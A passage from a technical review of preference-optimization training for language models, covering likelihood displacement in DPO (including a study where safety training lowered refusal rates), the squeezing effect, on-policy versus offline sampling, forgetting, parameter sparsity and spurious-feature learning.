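| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes", "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "maybe", "no", "never" |

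The two falls in probability for the pair "Yes" over "No" are harmless because the variants differ only in details such as capitalization or a leading space. Words with the opposite meaning gained probability when the preferred and rejected words were similar. Subtracting two similar token vectors removes most of what they share, including meaning. In the three-word example, the first coordinate cancels, so the step follows the second coordinate, where "Yes" has the largest value.

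Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interactions between many pairs or tokens, or the fine-tuning before DPO. These runs had one pair with one-token responses, and results were similar in models without the initial fine-tuning and in runs with IPO. So none of those factors is necessary, although more pairs can make displacement worse. When token vectors also change during training, the theory includes an extra term that always raises the preferred word's probability, so the fixed vectors in the example make displacement somewhat easier.

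### Which pairs cause displacement?

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so it changes the winner's log-probability by an amount proportional to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w^\top g_l .$$

The first term comes from pushing the winner up, and the second is the side effect of pushing the loser down. Training on a pair therefore lowers the winner's probability when the dot product of the two gradients exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured this dot product for a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. It was positive for 71.4% of them, so pushing the loser down usually pulls the winner down too, though not always by enough to outweigh the push up.

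Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure from the hidden states. They treated each hidden state as a free parameter and found that, for long responses, displacement depends on the dot products between the hidden states of the two responses. Each dot product has a token-matching coefficient, as in the comparison of explicit and implicit reward models. Most of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they checked, so they set them all to one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the winner's tokens, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the loser, then

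$$\text{CHES} = H_w^\top H_l - \|H_w\|^2 .$$

A higher score means the responses are more alike and predicts more displacement. If $H_w$ is $(3,1)$, a losing response with $H_l = (3,0)$ gives a score of $9 - 10 = -1$, and one with $H_l = (0,3)$ gives $3 - 10 = -7$.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a dataset by CHES, took subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores caused more displacement for every model. The highest-scoring pairs caused severe displacement, while the lowest-scoring ones raised the probability of their preferred responses. Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the dot product of their final hidden states.

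CHES also depends on response length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between hidden states of different responses are positive, so a longer loser usually has a higher score. For some purposes, Razin and colleagues therefore used a normalized version, which divides the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second term by the square of the winner's length.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

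The most worrying result comes from an attempt to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from the model and had a judge model label each as a refusal or not. They marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind.

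During DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The loss went down as intended, and the data contained no examples of helpfulness that might have competed with refusing.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Such a pair resembles "No" against "Never" in that the difference between the two has little to do with refusing, and a step that separates them can move probability to compliance. Training only on pairs of refusals still lowered the refusal rate. Training only on pairs of non-refusals did too, but this is weaker evidence for displacement, because each of those pairs marks a non-refusal as preferred. With a different set of responses, collected from many models and labelled by people, the preferred responses gained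 probability and the refusal rate didn't drop. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores or adding a supervised loss also prevented the drop.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute displacement to the negative gradient, the part of the update that pushes the rejected response down. If the hidden state is fixed and training adjusts only the token vectors, a negative step of strength $s$ on a token with probability $p_l$ lowers its logit by $s(1 - p_l)$ and raises the logit of every other token $i$ by $s\,p_i$. The largest increases therefore go to the other tokens that were already likely.

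For example, four tokens P, Q, R and S have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. A step with $s = 1$ gives:

| Token | Before | After pushing S down | After pushing P down |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| R | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| S | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

S had a probability of only 0.01, yet pushing it down raises P by 0.10, and most of that comes from Q and R. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved that the rejected token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. The effect on the rest depends on the distribution, and they tend to lose more when it is more peaked and the rejected token is less likely. Pushing down a likely token such as P takes much less from the other tokens, because there is more probability to redistribute. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*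 (2026) adds the general result that a single negative step never increases the entropy of the remaining tokens, a measure of how evenly probability is spread among them.

Responses in a fixed dataset often come from people or other models, so the model being trained may assign them low probability. To study DPO on such data, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response, including paraphrases of the winner and the loser. All of these log-probabilities fell, after at most a brief rise.

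The missing probability went to tokens that the model already favoured. At each position in the preferred response, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token. In one run, the sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. For a response of 100 tokens, the top token's typical probability would have risen from about 0.32 to 0.53. These top tokens don't necessarily form a coherent response, since the model predicts each one from the preceding text of the preferred response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

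They also made the rejected responses more likely before DPO by fine-tuning on both responses in each pair, instead of only the preferred one. If the squeezing depends on how likely the rejected responses are at the start, this should weaken it. The squeezing did weaken, with other responses losing probability more slowly and the most likely tokens gaining less. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the ordinary model's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time.

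### Why squeezing is not the whole explanation

Razin and colleagues object that DPO also has a positive gradient, which pushes the preferred response up. If the winner and loser are single tokens after the same text, the terms $s\,p_i$ from the two gradients cancel, so only the winner's logit rises and only the loser's falls, as in a table of independent logits. In the four-token example, preferring Q to S with $s = 1$ raises Q from 0.20 to 0.41 and lowers P to 0.52. Squeezing therefore can't cause displacement in the setting where Ren and Sutherland proved it. Displacement there requires the hidden state to change, as in the "No" and "Never" example.

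Ren and Sutherland accept that the gradients cancel when the preceding texts are identical, but argue that squeezing dominates when those texts differ. In long responses, the preceding texts differ after the first token where the two responses differ, so both mechanisms probably contribute. Squeezing moves probability to whatever was already likely, while a change in the hidden state moves it to tokens aligned with the difference between winner and loser, even if they were as unlikely as "Yes" was.

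A response outside the pair can also gain probability without any displacement. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raised the preferred responses and lowered the rejected ones as intended, but some of the lost probability went to a third group of responses that were not preferred in any pair. According to a theorem in the paper, non-preferred responses with a high initial probability are especially likely to gain this way.

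### Does the probability scatter at random?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) give a third account in *3D-Properties*. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the winner, $\pi_w$, and the loser, $\pi_l$. The loser's gradient is $\pi_w/\pi_l$ times as large as the winner's. As $\pi_l$ approaches zero, the loser's gradient goes to infinity and the winner's goes to zero (for $\beta$ below 1). They conclude that DPO stops promoting the winner and only suppresses the loser. The winner's probability then falls too, because the winner shares tokens and patterns with the loser, and the lost probability disperses "randomly" over unseen responses.

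The imbalance depends on the choice of variable. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are always equal in size and opposite in sign, and both shrink as the margin grows. Developers train neither probabilities nor log-probabilities directly, so a large derivative with respect to $\pi_l$ doesn't by itself show that training neglects the winner. The argument depends mainly on the shared tokens, which matter for the same reason as the similar gradients in Yang and colleagues' measurements.

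Yan and colleagues support their account with a small network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Eight of the responses appear in the pairs and start with a probability of 0.12 each. The preferred responses gain probability at first and later lose it, while the two unseen responses gain probability. This reproduces displacement, but two unseen responses per prompt are too few to show whether the dispersion is random. The other experiments suggest that it isn't random in language models, where the gains went to particular words or to the most likely tokens.

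Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, looked for the direction in which a whole training run moved the model. They had the final model answer held-out prompts and treated its answers as what training had been moving toward. At earlier checkpoints, they split the DPO gradient into its positive and negative parts and took the dot product of each part with the gradient that would make the final answers more likely. This shows whether each part was moving the model toward those answers.

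For Pythia-2.8B trained on UltraFeedback, the full DPO update pointed toward the final answers at every measured checkpoint, both on UltraFeedback prompts and on helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, which were not in the training set. This is partly true by construction, because the final answers come from the end of the same run. Looking at the positive and negative parts of the update separately is more informative. On UltraFeedback prompts, the positive part accounted for most of the movement toward the final answers, and the negative part had no clear effect. On HH-RLHF prompts, the positive part moved the model toward the final answers early in training, while the negative part moved it away. Later in training, the negative part moved it toward them and the positive part moved it away. In Qwen3-1.7B, too, the negative part pointed toward the final answers to HH-RLHF prompts only late in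 the run.

Rejected responses influence what the model does on unfamiliar prompts, mainly late in training. Whether this is good depends on the answers. Removing the negative gradient early or the positive gradient late lowered the model's win rate, so each was useful even while it pointed away from the final answers. When Wang and colleagues trained models only to avoid certain responses, the negative gradient pointed toward the final answers throughout. Squeezing seems to describe this kind of training better than it describes DPO, where the positive gradient changes the result.

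### When displacement is benign

A fall in the preferred response's probability may do little harm. Any particular long response has a tiny probability anyway, and a model can write an equally good answer in many other ways. If the preferred response in the data is mediocre, moving probability to a better one is an improvement. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

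The three-word example becomes mostly benign if we add a fourth word, "Nope", with the vector $(2,2)$. After the hidden state has moved a distance of 3, "Nope" has a probability of 0.70 and "Yes" 0.26. But this depends on when training stops. At a distance of 4 the two words are equally likely, and beyond that "Yes" is more likely.

Displacement is most dangerous when few responses are acceptable. A mathematics problem may have only one correct answer, so most of the alternatives that can gain probability are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. There are many acceptable ways to refuse a request, but displacement still moved probability to harmful answers.

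### Measurements from 2026

Recent experiments confirm that displacement is common, though they mostly use language models that are small or a few years old. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries for four epochs. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Quality fell along with the preferred summaries' probabilities, but other effects of overtraining could also have lowered quality.

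Pipano and colleagues also explain why the KL penalty behind DPO doesn't prevent displacement. They prove that the same DPO loss follows from a weaker objective, which applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset. If $t$ is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, its contribution to the penalty is proportional to $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as every response in the data, moving probability to it doesn't reduce the expected reward, and the penalty doesn't apply to it. Every optimal policy for the weaker objective therefore gives each response in the data at most 37% of its reference probability. This result is about optimal policies, so it can't be used to predict how far a given training run will lower these probabilities.

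Displacement also extends beyond the training pairs. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3-8B, the average log-probability of preferred responses fell on held-out pairs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, preferred and rejected responses both lost probability, while the model's most confident outputs gained it. It also reports that responses that were already unlikely lost a disproportionate amount.

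*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) found, in experiments that included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that a few tokens can account for much of the fall in a response's log-probability. If one token in a 100-token response drops from a probability of 0.5 to 0.0005, the response loses as much log-probability as if every token had become about 7% less likely. The drop is harmless if the probability moves to a synonym, but harmful if the token is the "not" in a refusal.

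Some papers use the word "displacement" more loosely. *ACPO* (2026) uses it for a result from DPO training of models that process both images and text, where the preferred responses' implicit reward rose early and then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to −25. By Razin and colleagues' definition, the preferred responses had not been displaced, because a positive implicit reward means that they were still more likely than under the reference policy.

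## Does learning from the model's own samples select a different policy?

Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of responses. On-policy training repeatedly samples responses from the model itself, scores them and updates the model. This changes which errors training can correct. If probability moves to a response outside a fixed dataset, as in likelihood displacement, the loss has no term that would move it back. In on-policy training, a response that gains probability is sampled more often, and if its reward is low, the updates reduce its probability.

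Take the C-heavy policy from the three-response example, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.9899. Suppose C is gibberish, so that A has a reward of 1 and the other two have 0. If the policy stores a separate logit $z_i$ for each response, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the response's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward, here 0.01. The gradient is about 0.0099 for A and −0.0099 for C, so A gains and C loses. DPO on comparisons of A and B has a gradient of zero for C's logit.

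The correction works only if the reward for C is accurate. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives C a score of 2, and training starts from the reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The average reward is then 0.8, and the gradient is 0.24 for C and 0.08 for A, so the policy moves toward C, which is gibberish, faster than toward A, the good answer.

Because of the factor $\pi_i$, a response that the model rarely produces has little influence on training. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a batch of fresh samples may contain none of the model's older, now rare behaviours, so training on that batch can't preserve them. Mixing in suitably weighted stored samples avoids this.

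DPO can also use fresh samples if a judge labels them. Kim and colleagues analysed a DPO step when each response has its own parameter. The step raises a response's implicit reward if the response wins more often than the model predicts, and the change is proportional to how often the response appears in the pairs. In online DPO, the pairs come from the current policy, so the change is proportional to the response's current probability, as in the gradient above.

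### Early comparisons of DPO and PPO

In 2024, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses labelled for helpfulness and safety. When they started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, the PPO-trained model gave safe responses 99.5% of the time and the DPO-trained model only 55.4%. DPO reached 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the starting model further on the dataset's safe responses, which made it more like the data.

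From this second starting point, the researchers replaced the dataset's responses with the model's own and used a reward model to label them. DPO's safety rate rose to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, but its helpfulness score was still about −3 after four rounds, compared with 4.47 for PPO. The fixed data also had problems unrelated to who wrote the responses. When the researchers removed pairs whose two responses had the same safety label, ordinary DPO reached a safety rate of 95.8%.

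The gap was widest on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The models wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten of them. A fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2% of the test problems before further training, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after ordinary DPO. Iterative DPO also trained on the model's own programs, so on-policy data alone can't explain PPO's lead.

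### How fresh do the samples need to be?

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, kept the DPO loss and the source of rewards fixed and changed only how often the sampling model received the latest weights. They also tested GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For chat, a reward model scored them. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent, were:

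| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, samples from the starting model only | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, sampler updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, sampler updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, sampler updated every step | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Even the offline run learned from the model's own responses, but these became outdated as the model changed. Updating the sampler every 100 steps was enough for mathematics (58.9%), though it made chat training unstable. DPO with fresh samples did about as well as GRPO, which suggests that sample freshness mattered more here than the choice between the two losses. Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO refreshed its samples far less often.

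Fresh samples may be more useful at some stages of training than at others. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that the kind of preference pairs DPO needs changes as alignment proceeds.

### RL's Razor

These policies differ in how well they do the task they trained on. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied a case closer to selection among equal fits, where many policies solve a new task. They argue that on-policy training tends to reach one close to the starting policy in KL divergence, even without a KL penalty.

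Suppose a prompt has a common correct answer with a starting probability of 0.4, a rare correct answer with 0.1 and a wrong answer with 0.5. Sampling from the model and keeping only correct answers raises the common answer's probability to 0.8 and the rare one's to 0.2. Among all policies that are always right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Training on a dataset that contains only the rare answer makes the model give that answer every time. This policy is also always right, but its divergence is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$.

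Shenfeld and colleagues proved that repeated filtering and refitting converges to the closest policy that is always right, for a suitable family of policies and a reward of 0 or 1. The proof requires every refit to be nearly exact, whereas practical policy gradients take one small step and then sample again. In the example, with a separate logit for each answer, the common answer's logit at first grows four times as fast as the rare one's, although both answers have the same reward. At 99% accuracy, the policy gives the common answer about 96% of the time and the rare one about 3%. In the limit it gives only the common answer, at a divergence of $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$. That is much closer to the start than always giving the rare answer, but it isn't the closest solution, and it loses diversity. Lanchantin and colleagues observed something similar in their mathematics runs, where the entropy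 of the next-token distribution fell sharply whenever they refreshed the samples.

The toy experiment in *RL's Razor* has ties of this kind. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit, and any digit of the same parity is a correct output, so for a 4 every even digit is correct. Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained the network on digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it on parity alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded any digit of the correct parity, reduced clothing recognition less than this supervised version did at the same parity accuracy.

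The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ from the starting policy $\pi_0$, averaged over prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. Supervised training on labels constructed to have the smallest possible divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So training on a fixed dataset can also lead to a solution near the starting policy, if the labels are chosen to keep this divergence small.

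In the language-model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed under GRPO but fell substantially under supervised fine-tuning, and KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. On the science questions, they also tested whether learning from wrong answers explained the difference between the two methods. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved like GRPO. SimPO, a preference loss like DPO's but without a reference policy, learned from fixed correct and incorrect answers and behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

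The fixed answers for mathematics and science came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, so they were also unlike what the small model would have written. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of sampling during training and using familiar answers. Another of their results favours familiarity as the explanation, because supervised training on responses from a model already trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself.

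### Does on-policy sampling itself prevent forgetting?

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of the sampling policy by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model (the student) to match the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter one (the teacher) on responses written by either model. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's responses and 73% with the teacher's. Regardless of which model wrote the responses, scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ but fell by 11 to 14 points at $5\times10^{-5}$. But training on its own responses helped the student generalize to harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle.

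This doesn't refute *RL's Razor*, because imitation removes most of the ties between equally good policies. The teacher supplies a target probability for every token, so sampling only determines the contexts in which the student is trained. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves a related result for a method in which a model learns from its own predictions made with extra context. The samples are on-policy, but those predictions set the target, which generally moves the model further in KL divergence than the same success rate requires. Sampling has more influence when the reward is 0 or 1, because such a reward doesn't specify how to divide probability among correct answers.

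The learning rate can't explain all the forgetting in *RL's Razor* either, since Shenfeld and colleagues tried several rates for each method and compared the best trade-offs. But a small divergence on the new task doesn't guarantee that old behaviour survives. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, and the models forgot earlier tasks. A KL penalty on the current task didn't prevent the forgetting, and it slowed learning on new tasks. They proved that the divergence on an old task's prompts limits how much reward the model can lose on that task. Divergence on the new task's prompts reflects this divergence only if the tasks are similar.

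The amount of change may also be too crude a measure. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation changed the distribution of a model's responses by almost the same amount, as measured by a metric other than KL. But the supervised model retained 83% of its earlier performance, while the distilled model retained 95%.

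### Why reinforcement learning changes few parameters

If on-policy training stays near the starting policy, it might also change few parameters. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after training with seven methods, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters changed by no more than $10^{-5}$. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% changed that little.

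The changed parameters were spread over nearly all the weight matrices, and the change to each matrix had almost full rank, unlike a LoRA update. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run but trained only the parameters that had changed in the original, all the final parameter values matched those of the original run to within $10^{-4}$. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed parameters, compared with 37% expected by chance.

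They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on responses to which the model already assigns high probability. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the parameters unchanged, while DPO on responses the model was unlikely to generate left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run hardly changed the sparsity.

Much of the sparsity may come from rounding, however. The models store their parameters in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so smaller changes can disappear. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a more precise format, performance was the same and the sparsity vanished. Piskorz and colleagues found that the learning rate affected sparsity much more than the source of the responses did. The choice of optimizer also matters, as the comparison of SGD with AdamW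 showed.

The updates are probably small because the samples are familiar to the model, but the number of changed parameters is a poor guide to behaviour. In the parity experiment, measures of the size of the weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, far less than KL divergence did.

### Repeated rounds of preference training

In theory, fresh samples can make DPO need far fewer comparisons. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, studied log-linear policies with judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting policy's samples cover the features that matter under the target policy, and let $R$ bound the size of the parameter change. To bring the parameters within $\varepsilon$ of the target, DPO on samples from the starting policy needs on the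 order of

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 100,000 comparisons against 5,000, ignoring constants and minor factors. The first round moves the policy into a region where its samples are more informative, and each later round benefits from this.

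Both procedures have the same target in this setting, so fresh samples reduce the data needed without changing the eventual solution. The solution does change if each round also replaces the reference policy with the latest policy. Suppose one exact round doubles the odds of response A over response B. If the reference stays fixed, later rounds leave these odds alone. If the reference moves, every round doubles them again, and after ten rounds they are 1,024 times their starting value. The policy eventually gives only the response with the highest reward. The paper therefore recommends keeping the original reference. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, however, leaving the reference fixed made response lengths more likely to collapse.

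The sampling distribution can also change the solution when the reference stays fixed. Chen and colleagues show that IPO multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends on its average win rate against sampled opponents. For example, if response A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that A beats C about 98% of the time. With a uniform reference and $\tau = 0.1$, sampling all three responses equally makes A about 4.2 times as likely as B. Sampling A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 raises this ratio to about 6.2. A and B both beat C nearly always, so comparisons with C hardly distinguish them, and sampling C less widens the gap.

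Training raises the probability of some responses, so sampling the next round's data from the trained policy can raise it further. Chen and colleagues proved that when preferences have a consistent order, repeated rounds with aggressive updates and mostly on-policy samples can collapse onto extreme solutions. When preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy can oscillate instead. DPO behaves similarly. The instability depends on how developers set up the training loop, since some combinations of sampling and reference updates guarantee convergence.

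### When the reward model is wrong

During on-policy training, the policy also samples responses that the reward model overrates, and training then makes those responses more likely. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models disagreed more as policy training continued, which suggests that this risk grows.

In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, one such error was the reward model's preference for long answers, and responses grew longer during online and semi-online training. The researchers limited this by choosing the checkpoint with the best reward after adjusting for length. Scores on the chat benchmarks still improved greatly, so the policy had learned more than to write longer answers.

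The drop was larger in mathematics, where online DPO on chat prompts alone reduced Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. In a model already trained on mathematics, the same chat training reduced accuracy from 58.7% to 33.3%. These runs used the model's own samples, so on-policy training didn't protect the earlier skill. Forgetting and a reward model that judges mathematics poorly could both have contributed. Training on chat and mathematics together, with a program checking the mathematical answers, gave 57.3% on Math500 and better chat scores than chat training alone.

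## Does training favour the intended feature or one that merely goes with it?

A spurious feature, such as length, often correlates with preferred responses in the training data but doesn't make a response better. D'Amour and colleagues distinguished two problems, either of which can lead a model to rely on such a feature. If length and quality fit the pairs equally well, the implicit bias of gradient descent determines which one the model uses. If using length improves the fit, any procedure that fits the data well will produce a model that uses it.

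For example, suppose the judges choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. A model that ignores length gives each response a 50% chance, for a loss of 0.693 on these pairs. A model that uses length can give the longer response a 60% chance and lower the loss to 0.673. A million more such pairs would only make this advantage more certain.

### Simplicity bias

Neural networks often fit their data with the simplest feature that works, which researchers call simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to measure the strength of this bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In one dataset, each example has 50 features, any one of which predicts the label perfectly. The first needs only a single threshold. Along each of the other 49, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so a model needs several thresholds to use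 it.

The trained networks used the first feature alone. Shuffling its values among the test examples reduced the predictions to chance, while shuffling all the other features made no difference. With images that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, the networks likewise used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

A network that used every feature could have kept its decision boundary much further from the examples. This is consistent with Lyu and Li's theorem about deep networks, which concerns the margin relative to the size of the parameters. A simple boundary can have a large margin by that measure and still lie close to the examples.

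Simplicity bias can persist even when the complex features are more predictive. In another version of the dataset, the simple feature carried no information for 10% of the examples, so a model using it alone could be at most 95% accurate, while each of the other features allowed perfect accuracy. The networks still relied exclusively on the simple feature.

More data can overcome the bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting the bits needed to describe both the model and its errors. If a complex feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example, it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 10,000 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the order this theory predicts.

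If the shortcut fits exactly as well as the intended feature, switching to the intended feature never improves the fit, however much of the same data is added. More data can also do harm when the unreliable cue is the more complex one, because it can let the model learn a cue that a small dataset would have kept it from learning.

### Gradient starvation

This happens partly because learning one feature slows the learning of others. The logistic loss gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, whichever feature produced the margin. Suppose every winner is one point better and three points longer than its loser. Gradient descent starting from zero then gives quality and length weights in the ratio 1 to 3. When the margin reaches 4, the quality weight is 0.4, the length weight is 1.2, and each pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018. If the responses had differed only in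 quality, the quality weight would be 4 at the same margin.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In one experiment, the researchers brightened the dog pictures in a training set and darkened the cat pictures. The network learned to classify by brightness alone, which did not help it classify unaltered pictures.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally analyses networks in the linearized regime, trained with the logistic loss and a small penalty on the parameters. If two features of unequal strength occur partly in the same examples, strengthening the dominant one lowers the trained network's response to the other. In a small experiment, two classes of points formed interlocking curves. When a slight shift let a straight line separate them, the network stopped using the vertical coordinate and drew its boundary very close to the points.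 Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam did not change this.

Gradient starvation is harmless, and can even prevent overfitting, if the dominant feature remains reliable on new inputs. In preference data, starvation should be weaker when ranking by length gets many pairs wrong, because those pairs keep a high weight in the gradient and the model continues to learn from them.

### The optimum for preference data

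In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) studied what happens with unlimited preference data. They split the features of a log-linear policy into causal ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones.

Let $w$ be the change in the weights from the reference policy, $\mu$ the average feature difference and $\Sigma$ the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$, called the second-moment matrix. At small margins $m$, the weight of a pair in the gradient is approximately $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{m}{4}$. With this approximation, the gradient of the DPO loss is

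$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma w, \qquad\text{which is zero when}\qquad \Sigma w = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu .$$

With one causal feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, each scaled so that its average squared difference is 1, this gives

$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the average product of the two differences and measures how closely they go together. Moya and colleagues call the contribution of $\mu_s$ mean bias. It is positive if winners have more of the spurious feature than losers on average. They call the contribution of $\rho\,\mu_c$ correlation leakage.

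Take quality as the causal feature and length as the spurious one, with $\beta = 1$, $\rho = 0.8$ and an average quality difference of 0.25:

| Average length difference | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | −1.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Because better responses tend to be longer, we would expect winners to be longer by $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$ even if nobody cared about length. When the difference is exactly 0.2, mean bias and leakage cancel. The policy rewards length when the difference is larger and penalizes it when the difference is smaller.

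### Is the spurious weight generically nonzero?

The paper's main theorem is that mean bias or a correlation between causal and spurious features makes the spurious weight nonzero for all combinations of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ except a set of measure zero, such as a line within a plane. In these exceptions, the effects of mean bias and correlation cancel. This need not be a coincidence, because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ come from the same judgments, and judges who ignore the spurious feature can produce exactly this cancellation.

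Suppose the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with true weights $\theta^\dagger$ that are zero for every spurious feature. Put the two responses in random order and let $d$ be the features of the first minus those of the second. The first response wins with probability $\sigma(\theta^{\dagger\top} d)$. The winner-minus-loser difference is then $d$, and otherwise it is $-d$, so its average is

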